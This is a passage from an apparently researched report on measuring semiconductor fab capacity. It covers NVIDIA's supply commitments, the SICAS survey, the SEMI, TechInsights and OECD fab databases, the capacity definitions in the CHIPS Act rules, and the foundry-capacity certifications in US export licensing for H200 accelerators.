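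Intel's reporting of internal foundry revenue put a value on work that its accounts had never before recorded as a sale. It showed investors that the factories were losing money, which the product divisions' profits had hidden. The revenue is much less useful for counting wafers, because Intel sets the internal prices itself. Intel says these prices are close to market prices, but no outside buyer has agreed to most of them. If Intel cut them by 10%, Intel Foundry's revenue would fall even if it made the same number of wafers. The revenue also includes packaging. Analysts can't work out the fabs' output from Intel's product sales either, because Intel buys some of its processor dies from TSMC.

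### What a fabless company's accounts show

The evidence in NVIDIA's accounts consists of dollar amounts for orders it has promised to pay for, deposits, and goods it already holds. The promised orders are by far the largest. They rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Hudson Labs, a firm that analyses company filings, gives $119 billion for the following quarter and $279 billion for July. The total was $390 billion by the quarter NVIDIA reported in November, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

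NVIDIA had revenue of $115.8 billion that quarter and a gross margin of 74.8%, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. By a rough calculation, the $390 billion in commitments would pay for more than 13 quarters of production at that rate. NVIDIA expects to grow, so it will probably use up the commitments sooner, but it has still made claims on its suppliers years in advance.

The total does not show how many wafers those claims cover. Hudson Labs lists memory, data centre infrastructure and manufacturing facilities among the reasons for the jump in July. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* suggests that memory alone made up more than half of that quarter's total. Memory prices were rising, so some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more chips. Other large totals in the news are broader. *Nvidia's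 revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports $540 billion, but this includes commitments to customers.

NVIDIA is more specific about where the capacity is. A November 2026 announcement from the company names TSMC for 5nm and 3nm wafers and CoWoS, and two contractors, Amkor and SPIL, for additional advanced packaging. It also describes an agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates, the small circuit boards on which chip packages sit. Kinsus plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to NVIDIA to more than 3.5 times its present level, with production starting in the second half of 2027 and the full increase due in the third quarter of 2028. An accelerator cannot ship without a substrate, but a database of fabs would not include Kinsus's plant. The announcement gives a growth multiple but no number of units, as with TSMC's newest lines.

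Deposits show only part of a company's claim on supply. *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of one of the company's quarterly reports, lists $3.5 billion in prepaid supply and capacity agreements, equal to about 7% of the $50.3 billion in commitments at the same date. A deposit is stronger evidence in one respect, because the buyer has already paid and the supplier may be using the money to buy machines.

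NVIDIA's inventory, which shows what suppliers have already delivered, rose 48% from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. It will have included memory, finished systems, and processor dies waiting for packaging. TSMC's shipments can therefore rise months before NVIDIA sells more accelerators. The accounts value inventory at cost and do not break it down by chip, so one cannot convert it into a number of dies.

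NVIDIA's commitments also may not lead to sales. According to the same summary, the company took a $4.5 billion charge early in its 2026 financial year, after the United States began to require export licences for the H20, an accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market. The charge covered stock it could not sell and orders it had already placed. NVIDIA had reserved the capacity, and suppliers had used part of it, but the chips did not reach their intended customers.

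### Counting the same wafers twice

The capacity NVIDIA reserves at a foundry is part of the capacity the foundry has already reported, so adding the two counts the same wafers twice. Suppose a foundry can start 100,000 wafers a month and has promised 40,000 to one designer and 30,000 to another. Adding the three figures gives 170,000, but the foundry can still start at most 100,000. With those reservations in place, a third designer could get no more than 30,000.

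Several companies along the supply chain can count the same wafers, even if each company's figure is correct. TSMC counts a wafer when it ships it, NVIDIA holds the dies in inventory, and Amkor may count them as packaging work. To estimate supply, one has to count at a single stage, then use the other figures to check whether that stage is the one in shortest supply.

A supplier may build a new line because a customer has promised to fill it, as Kinsus plans to do. The line should still be counted only once, in the supplier's figures, and only after the machines are in place.

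### Market share under "Foundry 2.0"

Companies also publish market shares, which readers sometimes take as shares of capacity. TSMC's "Foundry 2.0" market, which adds packaging and non-memory integrated makers to the foundries, shows how much depends on the definition. When TSMC introduced the term in July 2024, it put the foundry market of 2023 at about $115 billion under the old definition and close to $250 billion under the new one. Its own revenue that year was about $69 billion:

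69 ÷ 115 = 60%  69 ÷ 250 = 28%

TSMC's share fell by more than half, though neither its fabs nor its competitors' fabs had changed. A lower share has some appeal for a company that might otherwise draw antitrust scrutiny, but TSMC's stated reason was that integrated makers such as Intel had entered the foundry business.

Under the new definition, TSMC's share of revenue rose from 28% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, so its revenue grew much faster than that of the rest of this wider market. But TSMC can gain share by selling more wafers, charging more for them or doing more packaging.

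The wider market is also harder to measure. A foundry's revenue is what customers pay for manufacturing, whereas Intel's sales include the value of its designs. To combine them, an analyst has to decide how much of an integrated maker's revenue counts as manufacturing, and most of these companies have no internal bill like Intel Foundry's to base that on. The old definition avoided this problem by excluding their internal production, but that left out some of the largest fabs in the world.

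## Industry surveys and fab databases

From the mid-1990s until 2011, a quarterly survey of competing chipmakers called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS) published totals showing how much of the world's chip fab capacity was in use. Since it ended, people who want a global figure have relied mostly on databases of analysts' capacity estimates for individual fabs.

### The SICAS survey

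SICAS began in 1994 with the support of industry associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Any chipmaker could join, and SICAS (2009) lists 27 members. Each quarter, every member sent its capacity and its actual wafer starts to an independent agency. The agency shared only worldwide totals, even with members.

The rules made the companies' figures easier to compare than the ones they publish for investors. All members calculated capacity as if each fab ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week, 52 weeks a year. They reported only their own fabs and left out wafers they bought from other chipmakers, so an integrated maker and its foundry could not both count the same wafer. They gave capacity in thousands of wafers per week, converted to 200mm equivalents for nearly all chips.

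That unit can cause trouble. For the third quarter of 2007, Semiconductor Digest (2007) gives a capacity of "2288.1M" wafer starts per week and actual starts of "2044.9M", for a utilisation of 89.4%. If M meant million, the industry could have processed 2.3 billion wafers a week. It means thousand here, as in Roman numerals, and the tables in the same article have the heading "WSPW x 1000". To convert to months, one multiplies by 52 weeks and divides by 12:

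capacity: 2,288,100 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ 9.9 million a month

actual starts: 2,044,900 × 52 ÷ 12 ≈ 8.9 million a month

SICAS also broke the total down by wafer size, which could matter more than the total. In the second quarter of 2009, as the industry came out of the financial crisis, overall utilisation was 76.7%, but 300mm fabs were at 91.9%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would have known that almost a quarter of the industry's capacity was free, but not that its most modern fabs were nearly full.

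The SICAS survey counted wafers started, whereas most company figures count wafers shipped. SICAS put foundry utilisation at 83.1% in that quarter, up 33 points, which implies about 50% in the first quarter of 2009. Jewell's calculation from TSMC and UMC shipments gives 35% for the same quarter. The two groups of foundries were not identical, but a gap in this direction would be expected at the bottom of a slump, because fabs were already starting more wafers and had not yet shipped them.

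In 2011 TSMC, UMC and the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya left the survey. TSMC considered detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process node, to be trade secrets, its spokeswoman told EE Times (*SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report*, 2012). UMC followed because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry remaining in it, and "a data pool of one" would have revealed its figures.

Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, told EE Times that SICAS had covered 88% of world capacity in the 1990s and 70% just before the Taiwanese companies left. Without them it covered 57%. The US Semiconductor Industry Association published the last SICAS report in February 2012, for the final quarter of 2011.

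Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warns that most comparisons with earlier quarters had become invalid, but suggests adding to the SICAS total the wafer capacity that TSMC and UMC still published. This restored the total but not the split by process node, which TSMC wanted to keep private.

Three years later, Jewell wrote that there had been no reliable figures for world capacity since SICAS disbanded. Utilisation figures still appear. For example, IC Insights' *Wafer Capacity Forecast to Climb 8.7% As 10 New Fabs Enter Production* (2022) puts the world rate at 93.8% for 2021 and forecasts 93.0% for 2022. These rates come from the firm's own forecasting rather than from a pooled count of wafer starts like the SICAS rates, although they look equally precise.

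### Building a database fab by fab

SEMI sells two large fab databases as Excel files. One is a snapshot of the previous quarter and the other extends a year or more ahead. SEMI's *World Fab Watch* (2026) covers more than 1,600 fabs and pilot lines, with fields including products, wafer size, cleanroom area, costs, "geometry" (the process node) and monthly capacity. It has no field for wafer starts, so subscribers cannot calculate utilisation from it, whereas SICAS's readers could do so from SICAS's data.

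SEMI's analysts use company filings, investor presentations, spending plans, production schedules and industry sources, and check the results against equipment sales statistics. They then apply "best-educated estimates", according to SEMI's *World Fab Forecast* (2026).

Suppose that a company announces a fab for 40,000 wafers a month and expects to spend $15 billion on its machines. If its accounts suggest that it has spent $6 billion so far, an analyst might enter a capacity of 16,000, or 40% of the target. This would be too high if many of the machines were still waiting for installation. It would also be too high if the company had bought plenty of lithography machines but few for etching, because the etching machines would then be the bottleneck. (The example is invented, and a real analyst would have other clues, such as the production schedule.)

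The research firm TechInsights maintains a similar database for 300mm fabs only. Its *Global 300mm Fab Capacity Trends and Strategic Outlook* (2025) describes a quarterly record of more than 300 active, planned and inactive sites, with figures from 2010 to 2030. It shows which fabs can use EUV lithography, a useful detail for anyone interested in AI chips.

The two organisations collaborate on SEMI's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Monitor*, a quarterly report that also covers fab capacity. SEMI (2026) names one analyst from each as the report's principal analysts. If their databases agree on a fab, both entries may come from the same press release.

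SEMI expects spending on fab equipment to grow by 29% in 2026, to $159 billion, but installed capacity to grow by only 5%. Capacity can grow more slowly than spending because new processes need more machine time per wafer, some of the money pays for upgrades, and machines bought late in the year add little capacity until the next. Growth of 5% is fairly ordinary, so wafer capacity alone doesn't show the scale of the build-up for AI.

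### Do the totals fit together?

TechInsights' *300mm Fab Capacity to Surpass 10M Wafers per Month in 2025* (2025) projects just over 10 million wafer starts a month at 300mm fabs. SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook* (2026) gives 7.9 million for 200mm fabs in 2026. Together these come to about 18 million, but SEMI (2024) forecast a world total of more than 30 million for 2024, which leaves an apparent gap of about 12 million wafers a month.

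Most of the gap between the SEMI and TechInsights totals comes from the units. SEMI's world total is in 200mm equivalents, according to a footnote in its announcement, and converting TechInsights' 10 million to the same unit gives 22.5 million. The years also differ. SEMI expected 6.4% growth from 29.6 million, which puts its 2024 total at about 31.5 million, and in January 2025 SEMI (2025) forecast 33.6 million for 2025. SEMI also expected 200mm capacity to grow 3% to 7.9 million in 2026, which puts the 2025 figure at about 7.7 million.

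SEMI also has its own 300mm figure. In June 2025, it forecast that capacity would grow 7% a year from the end of 2024 to reach 11.1 million wafers a month by 2028 (SEMI, 2025). That growth rate implies 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and 9.1 million at the end of 2025. The table compares the two versions for 2025, in millions of 200mm equivalents a month.

| | Using SEMI's 300mm figure | Using TechInsights' 300mm figure |
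|---|---|---|
| 300mm fabs | 20.4 | 22.5 |
| 200mm fabs | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Sum | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| SEMI's world total | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| Remainder for smaller wafers | 5.5 | 3.4 |

Smaller wafers are common, especially for power chips, so both versions are possible. They imply that wafers under 200mm make up between 10% and 16% of the world's capacity, which is a wide range for something SEMI tries to count fab by fab. TechInsights' 300mm figure is also about 10% higher than SEMI's. A difference of that size could come from the date each firm chose within the year, how each treats fabs that are still adding machines, or real disagreement about particular sites.

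Readers can make the same mistake with units when comparing two figures from SEMI. In January 2025, SEMI forecast a capacity of 2.2 million wafers a month for 7nm and smaller processes in 2025. In June, it forecast 982,000 for the same processes and year. The two forecasts agree, because the June figure counts actual 300mm wafers, and 982,000 of those equal about 2.2 million 200mm wafers (982,000 × 2.25).

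The database's total can be checked against the survey for 2007, but not for today. SEMI's *A Changing Picture for Fab Investments and Capex* (2008) expected world capacity to grow 6% to 15.6 million 200mm equivalents a month by the end of 2008, which implies 14.7 million at the end of 2007. SICAS's figure for the third quarter of 2007, 9.9 million, is 67% of that. McClean estimated that the survey covered 70% before the Taiwanese companies left, so SEMI's total for 2007 looks about right.

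### The OECD's count of fabs

In *The chip landscape*, published in December 2025, the OECD combined the commercial databases into one for governments. It contains 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 were in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines. The database counts a fab as in production from "first silicon", the trial run that tests the whole process, so a few of the 1,326 may not yet have sold any chips.

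Most of the OECD's data came from SEMI's World Fab Watch for the third quarter of 2025. The OECD added TechInsights' 300mm data from September 2024 and another TechInsights database from the summer of 2023, then corrected entries using company accounts, interviews and news reports. Some of the data was therefore two years older than SEMI's. Contracts with SEMI and TechInsights prevent the OECD from publishing figures that would identify individual firms, so readers cannot check the entry for a particular fab.

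The OECD found that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the capacity in production, and that ten companies had about half of the world's capacity. In Japan, 73 companies run fabs, but the largest five have 58% of the country's capacity. The top five have a larger share in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Germany. Of the nine economies with the most capacity, China is the only one where the top five companies have less than half of the total.

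These numbers have no confidence intervals. A confidence interval describes how far an estimate might be from the true value because of, for example, which fabs happened to be sampled. The OECD did not take a sample; it had one figure per fab, often an analyst's guess, and no measured values to compare the guesses with. It describes the data as "industry-informed assumptions rather than direct observations", and an interval calculated from such data would imply a precision that nobody has established.

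The uncertainty is still not small, and comparing independent sources gives some idea of its size. The 10% difference between SEMI's and TechInsights' figures for 300mm capacity is probably a better guide to the error than the number of decimal places reported. For a single process node, the error can be far larger.

### Capacity that outside designers can use

The OECD also sorted fabs by business model, but only for the 50 largest manufacturers, which have 82% of world capacity. Most foundry capacity is in China and Taiwan, the only economies where foundries have more than half of domestic capacity. In the United States, integrated manufacturers would still have more than half after the planned expansions. Some Chinese integrated manufacturers fall outside the top 50, so China's foundry share may be a little lower than it appears.

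Only integrated makers produce commodity memory (DRAM and flash). South Korea has more memory capacity than any other country, so it has hardly any capacity at companies that work purely as foundries.

A fabless designer cannot readily use an integrated maker's spare capacity. Before designing a chip, engineers need the fab's design rules, models of how its transistors behave, and tested building blocks. A foundry prepares these for customers. An integrated maker that sells only its own chips has little reason to do so and may consider the information a trade secret. Its machines may also be unsuitable. The OECD notes that a fab optimised for power or analog chips cannot make logic or memory.

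Two foundries with the same process node may not be interchangeable. In an OECD example, a designer's power-management chip uses a 40nm process that combines logic with high-voltage transistors. Another foundry's 40nm process for radio chips would be of little use as a second source, though both processes would count toward the world's 40nm capacity.

The OECD's "IDM-foundry" category covers integrated manufacturers that also accept outside orders. It makes more capacity look available than outsiders actually use. Intel is in this category, yet nearly all of its factories' revenue in 2023 came from its own product divisions. Because the category describes what a fab offers, estimating how much capacity a new customer could get also requires knowing how much the owner has reserved for its own products.

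### Counting one fab under several chip types

Many fabs can make several kinds of chip, and the databases do not record how many wafers go to each. The OECD therefore counts a fab's entire capacity under every type it can make. A fab with 40,000 WSPM that offers processes for both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each category, even if nearly all the chips it makes are analog.

The table shows how much this matters for each type. The last column is the capacity of China's fabs, in millions of 200mm equivalents a month.

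| Chip type | Fabs that can make it | Share that can make only this | China's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and discrete | 475 | 54% | 6.28 |
| Analog | 345 | 27% | 3.64 |
| Mature logic (20nm and above) | 244 | about 25% | 4.23 |
| Commodity memory | 79 | over 88% | 2.37 |
| Specialty memory | 72 | about 1% | 0.92 |
| Advanced logic (below 20nm) | 48 | 96% | 0.39 |

The last column adds up to 17.8 million wafers a month for China, while SEMI forecast 8.6 million for all of China's fabs in 2024. The fab counts add up to 1,263, although the comparison includes only 810 distinct fabs. The OECD left out another 375 fabs because it could not assign them to any type.

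Multiple counting makes it very hard to judge whether the world has too many fabs for mature chips, a question that matters in trade disputes with China. If demand for power chips fell, some fabs could switch to analog, and the figures would not change. Multiple counting is less of a problem for AI accelerators. Nearly all advanced logic fabs make only advanced logic, and most commodity memory fabs make only memory, so the totals for these two types overlap little.

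These categories are still broad. Taiwan has 1.55 million WSPM of advanced logic capacity, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million, but "advanced" here includes 14nm and 16nm processes, which are several generations too old for the latest accelerators. The commodity memory category combines flash and DRAM, but only DRAM is used in HBM.

### One process node per fab

The databases are weak at separating 3nm and 5nm wafers from the rest, which would be useful for counting accelerator capacity. SEMI records only one node for each fab, often the smallest the fab can make. TechInsights records several, with a rough share of capacity for each. In one of the OECD's examples, SEMI lists a fab at 40nm, while TechInsights lists it at 40, 65, 90 and 130nm.

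If this fab can start 50,000 wafers a month, 10,000 of them at 40nm, SEMI's method would count all 50,000 as 40nm. That is five times the true figure, and it would understate capacity at older nodes by 40,000 wafers a month. The error tends to run in the same direction at every fab where SEMI lists the smallest node, so adding more fabs does not cancel it out.

The OECD compared the node lists for two companies and found that they did not match.

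| Foundry | The company's own list (nm) | SEMI's database (nm) | TechInsights' database (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |
| GlobalFoundries | 12, 22, 28, 40, 45, 55, 90, 130 | omits 28, 55 and 130; adds 9 and 180 | (no comparison) |

Only 3nm and 28nm appear in all three lists for Samsung. SEMI's list has no entry for 4nm, 5nm or 7nm, so an analyst searching it for 5nm capacity would find none at Samsung. SEMI also lists a 9nm process for GlobalFoundries, which is more advanced than anything the company says it offers. Some of the differences may only be in the labels, since companies often sell variants of a process under different numbers, but the databases do not indicate which ones.

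Grouping nodes into ranges reduces the problem. The OECD uses seven ranges, the smallest being below 6nm. This range is useful for measuring capacity for AI chips because a fab needs EUV machines to make them at these sizes. The next range, from 6nm to just under 22nm, contains most DRAM and flash capacity as well as logic. Almost 80% of South Korea's capacity is in this range, mainly because of memory. A chart of capacity by node that did not separate memory from logic could make South Korea look like the leading maker of 7nm and 14nm processors.

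### Hidden fabs and fabs that never open

The OECD thinks its estimate of China's capacity is probably too low. Chinese companies have little reason to advertise new fabs while other governments accuse them of building too many, or to describe technology that might attract sanctions. In some cases, commercial databases added investments in Chinese fabs only after journalists reported them. The missing capacity could include production lines for AI processors, whose output other analysts estimate from equipment and chip sales.

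Figures for future capacity can be too high, because a company may announce a fab and never finish it. The chipmaker ams-OSRAM began an expansion at Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022. A 2023 database update gave it a high chance of starting operations in the fourth quarter. The company scaled the project back in 2024, and later updates no longer show it opening in the near future. The OECD found similar revisions for Intel's planned fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and for Samsung fabs in Pyeongtaek, South Korea.

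SEMI's forecast for the third quarter of 2026 includes 150 future sites among its 1,612 entries and assigns them varying probabilities. These probabilities help in estimating a world total, because some projects will fail and others will go ahead. They are less useful for estimating one country's leading-edge capacity, which may depend on two or three fabs. In the OECD's data, upcoming fabs would raise US advanced logic capacity by 0.62 million WSPM, or 74%, but a delay at one large site could remove much of that increase.

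The OECD's "planned" category includes both fabs that may start construction next quarter and fabs that are five or more years away, so analysts cannot use the upcoming capacity figures to forecast capacity in any particular year.

### Shares by wafers and shares by value

SEMI expected the Americas to have capacity for 3.1 million wafers a month in 2024, about 10% of the world total. Politicians and industry groups often use shares like this to show how far a country has fallen behind. A country's share of value added, roughly sales minus payments to suppliers, can be very different.

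The OECD estimates that design accounts for about half of the value added in the whole semiconductor supply chain. If American companies did half of the world's chip design, for example, that work alone would give the United States about a quarter of the industry's value added. NVIDIA's gross profit in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was about $87 billion, or around 70% of TSMC's revenue for all of 2025. This profit adds nothing to the American share of the industry when that share is measured in wafers.

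A country's share of wafer capacity can also differ from its share by value when it has many fabs. SEMI forecast that China would have capacity for 8.6 million wafers a month in 2024, about 1.5 times Taiwan's 5.7 million. But SMIC earns about $2,100 for each 300mm-equivalent wafer, and TSMC earns about $7,500. If all the fabs in each place earned those prices and were equally busy, China's would bring in about 42% as much as Taiwan's. This assumption is crude, since China also has memory makers and Taiwan has many old fabs, but average prices would have to be very different from these to put China ahead by value.

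SEMI expected foundry capacity of 12.6 million 200mm-equivalent wafers a month in 2025. TSMC's 3.2 million is about a quarter of that, but its share of foundry revenue under the old definition was 60% in 2023. The gap between the two shares is so large that the difference in years hardly matters.

A country's share also depends on whether it is calculated by fab location or company headquarters. The OECD assigns wafers by fab location, while studies of value may use headquarters, whose location is not always obvious. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland, and has fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian, although Singapore has the largest share of its wafer capacity.

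## How governments define and count capacity

A government that attaches conditions to a subsidy needs a definition of capacity that would hold up in a dispute, whereas a commercial database can fill a gap with an analyst's best guess. The United States wrote such a definition to carry out the CHIPS Act of 2022, which set aside $39 billion to encourage domestic chip manufacturing. A company that accepts an award must agree not to materially expand its chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern", such as China, for ten years. If it breaks the agreement, the government can recover the full award.

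### A different unit for each kind of facility

The definition comes from NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023). NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the part of the Commerce Department that runs the subsidy programme. The same four units appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity*:

| Facility | Unit of capacity |
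|---|---|
| Plant that makes blank wafers | wafers per year |
| Fab | wafer starts per year |
| Fab for designs that bond two wafers together | stacked wafers per year |
| Packaging plant | packages per year |

NIST adopted yearly figures after companies argued that a monthly figure could give too much weight to one unusual month. The change makes no difference for a steady fab, since 40,000 wafer starts a month is 480,000 a year. For a fab that is still growing, the definition doesn't specify whether capacity is the number of wafers it can start during the year or its final monthly rate multiplied by 12. If a fab grows evenly from 20,000 to 40,000 wafer starts a month over a year, the first method gives about 360,000 and the second gives 480,000.

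The legal definition of capacity also leaves out wafer size. If a company replaced a 200mm line with a 300mm line that starts the same number of wafers, it would process 2.25 times as much silicon area with no increase in its legal capacity.

### The 5% test for "material expansion"

NIST's first proposal, in March 2023, would have treated any new space or equipment that raised a facility's capacity by more than 5% as a material expansion. Companies objected that fabs replace and upgrade machines all the time. Under the final rule, published that September, an expansion is material only if the company adds a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space, and capacity rises by more than 5% as a result. NIST reasoned that cleanroom space, unlike wafer starts, does not ordinarily fluctuate or change with routine upgrades, and that officials can monitor it more easily.

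This allows some large increases. A fab limited by its EUV machines could gain 18% in capacity by upgrading them in its existing cleanroom, but a new hall that added 6% would break the limit.

The result also depends on the baseline capacity that the company and the government write into their agreement. Companies pointed out that a fab's designed capacity can be well above what it produces when the agreement is signed. NIST responded by letting the government record the planned capacity of a fab that is still installing machines, or some lower figure. For example, a fab might have machines for 300,000 wafers a year and a plan for 480,000. If the baseline is 300,000, new space could add 15,000 wafers a year, whereas if it is 480,000, the fab could grow to 504,000.

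Existing facilities that make "legacy" chips, which for logic means 28nm or older, are exempt from the 5% limit, but they lose this exemption if new space or lines raise their capacity by 10% or more. Beyond that threshold, a company can still expand legacy production if at least 85% of the output, by value, goes into products used in the country concerned. Memory stacks for AI chips would not qualify as legacy products, because NIST excludes packaging that connects dies with vertical wires through the silicon.

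The September wording defined material expansion as growth at "an existing facility", which could suggest that a company was free to build a new fab in China. A second rule with the same title, *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (Federal Register, December 2023), added "any construction of a new facility" to the definition, with no minimum size. A company with a fab of 200,000 wafer starts a month could add space for another 10,000 at that fab, but building a separate fab for 1,000 would count as a material expansion.

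### A site that does several steps

Many sites combine several kinds of facility, and the four units cannot be added together. The table shows a hypothetical site that builds new space for two of its three operations.

| Part of the site | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fab | 480,000 wafer starts a year | 480,000 | 0% |
| Fab for bonded flash memory | 100,000 stacked wafers a year | 104,000 | 4% |
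| Packaging plant | 60 million packages a year | 72 million | 20% |

If the agreement lists three facilities, the packaging plant has gone over the limit. If it lists the whole site as one facility, nobody can calculate a percentage without deciding how many packages equal a wafer. NIST does not define "facility" as a standalone term, so the boundaries would have to come from each agreement. The units make much sense only if the agreement lists the operations separately.

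A change of product can still make capacity counts misleading. If a flash memory fab begins bonding its wafers in pairs, its unit changes to stacked wafers and its capacity will seem to have halved. A packaging plant that moves from small chips to large accelerators will likewise handle far fewer packages, so its owner could build another hall without exceeding the plant's earlier capacity figure.

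A company that plans an expansion must tell the government its current and planned capacity and process node, and a senior executive must certify the details. These figures should be better than those in commercial databases, but NIST expected the rule to affect fewer than ten companies and to produce at most ten notifications a year. It also thought an undeclared expansion would probably be noticed, because the trade press follows new fabs closely. That is probably true of the large international companies that receive awards, although commercial databases have missed some Chinese companies' fabs.

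### Certifying that exports do not divert foundry capacity

American export rules for AI chips use capacity in another way. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, presumed that it would refuse licences to sell certain accelerators to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for NVIDIA's H200, an accelerator two generations older than Rubin, and for chips of similar or lower performance.

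The policy limits memory bandwidth and total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The TPP limit is 21,000, and the H200's TPP is about 15,800.

An applicant must certify several things about supply, with "necessary supporting data":

- exports will not delay any order from a customer in the United States for the applicant's own advanced chips;
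- global foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips of a similar or more advanced node for US users "will not be diverted" to the exports;
- exports of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of what US customers have received.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS applies the last limit to the number of products shipped, but in the regulation itself it applies the limit to their total TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model but could differ if one application covered several models.

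The half-share limit is fairly easy to check from sales records. The foundry certification is much harder to check because it concerns what a foundry would have made without the exports. BIS does not specify what data would be enough. For chips from stock, production records could show that the foundry started the wafers before the exporter planned the sale. For new production, the foundry could provide its monthly capacity at the relevant node, its commitments to each customer and any orders it had turned down.

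Suppose a foundry can start 50,000 wafers a month at the H200's node and has orders for 45,000. An exporter that needs 2,000 wafers could show that they fit within the spare 5,000. If the foundry is full, the exporter would have to show that its wafers displace chips meant for users outside the United States. A foundry knows which company placed an order, but often not where the finished chip will be used. Chipmakers raised the same difficulty with NIST over its 85% test for legacy products.

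Spare capacity at one node may not be enough to satisfy the certification either, because the certification also covers more advanced chips. 5nm and 3nm lines use many of the same kinds of machine, so a foundry could in some cases have moved idle 5nm machines to 3nm work for American customers.

The chip quantities that governments license can be too small to detect in a manufacturer's published output. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States has licensed up to 100,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer. The H200's processor die measures about 814 square millimetres, so a wafer holds around 63, of which 44 would work at a yield of 70%. One buyer's full allowance would then take about 2,300 wafers. TSMC shipped about 1.25 million wafers a month in 2025, so 2,300 would not show up in its published totals.

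### Why foundry capacity, and not memory or packaging?

Those 100,000 accelerators would also need 600,000 stacks of HBM, six for each accelerator, and space on TSMC's packaging lines. Either the memory or the packaging could be scarcer than processor wafers. An exporter might therefore truthfully certify that it had diverted no foundry capacity, while using memory or packaging that American buyers were waiting for.

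BIS gives no reason for naming only foundry capacity. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026), uses the broader phrase "global semiconductor production capacity", which could include memory and packaging, but applicants must meet the regulation's terms. The regulation's reference to "similar node" chips suggests that it means wafer fabrication, because a process node describes how a fab makes the wafer. TSMC's "Foundry 2.0" definition could still support counting the company's packaging as foundry capacity. HBM is harder to count that way because integrated manufacturers make it.

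The certification about delays covers part of this gap. If NVIDIA used scarce memory for H200s and delivered Rubin accelerators late to an American customer, it would violate that certification whatever the cause of the delay. But the certification covers only the applicant's own products, so if another American chip designer could not get memory because NVIDIA had bought it for exports, neither certification would clearly apply.

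BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate. It also requires an independent American laboratory to test chips from every shipment and confirm their performance. The rule requires no similar outside check on capacity, so BIS must rely on the applicant's data or ask the foundry directly.

### Where the export rule stands

The first H200s licensed under the new policy reached China in August 2026. According to James, most of each buyer's allowance must stay outside the mainland. In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. If so, staff may have had little time to examine evidence about foundry capacity.

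NVIDIA does not seem to expect much from these sales. In its forecast for the quarter after October 2026, it assumes no revenue from data centre computing in China, according to secwatch.observer.

BIS issued more chip controls in November 2026, mainly to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries' data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the main changes, and the H200 certification is not among them, so it appears to remain in force. The new controls apply to data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. This threshold is set in computing power, so officials can apply it without knowing about wafers, yields or packaging.

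### Are fabless designers manufacturers?

Fabless companies, which statisticians call "factoryless goods producers", are hard to classify. Classing NVIDIA as a manufacturer would give the United States a very large manufacturer with no fabs, while classing it as a trader would group it with wholesalers that resell goods designed by others.

The argument for classifying a factoryless chip company as a manufacturer is that it designs the product, owns the intellectual property, directs production and bears the loss if nobody buys the chips. Classifying it as a trader would also make manufacturing appear to shrink whenever an integrated company sold its fabs but kept selling the same chips. The argument against is that manufacturing statistics are supposed to describe the transformation of materials. American unions and consumer groups also argued that including factoryless companies would make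 US manufacturing look healthier and hide the loss of factory jobs to other countries.

The economists Andrew Bernard and Teresa Fort estimated in 2013 that reclassifying factoryless establishments would have moved between 595,000 and 1.3 million American workers from wholesale trade to manufacturing in 2007. Their estimate covers all industries, including clothing, electronics and chips.

The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the industry classification that federal agencies use, decided in 2011 to classify factoryless producers under manufacturing and gave agencies until 2017 to make the change. The Census Bureau added questions about contract manufacturing to its 2012 economic census, but in 2014 the budget office dropped the deadline, citing early research results and many public comments. The 2017 and 2022 versions of the classification did not include the change.

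US agencies classify chip companies inconsistently. Statistical agencies assign a code to each establishment, usually a single location, rather than to the whole company. A fabless company's design centre could therefore fall under research services, its head office under company management and its sales office under wholesale trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which uses an older system to sort companies' financial filings, gives NVIDIA the same semiconductor code as Intel.

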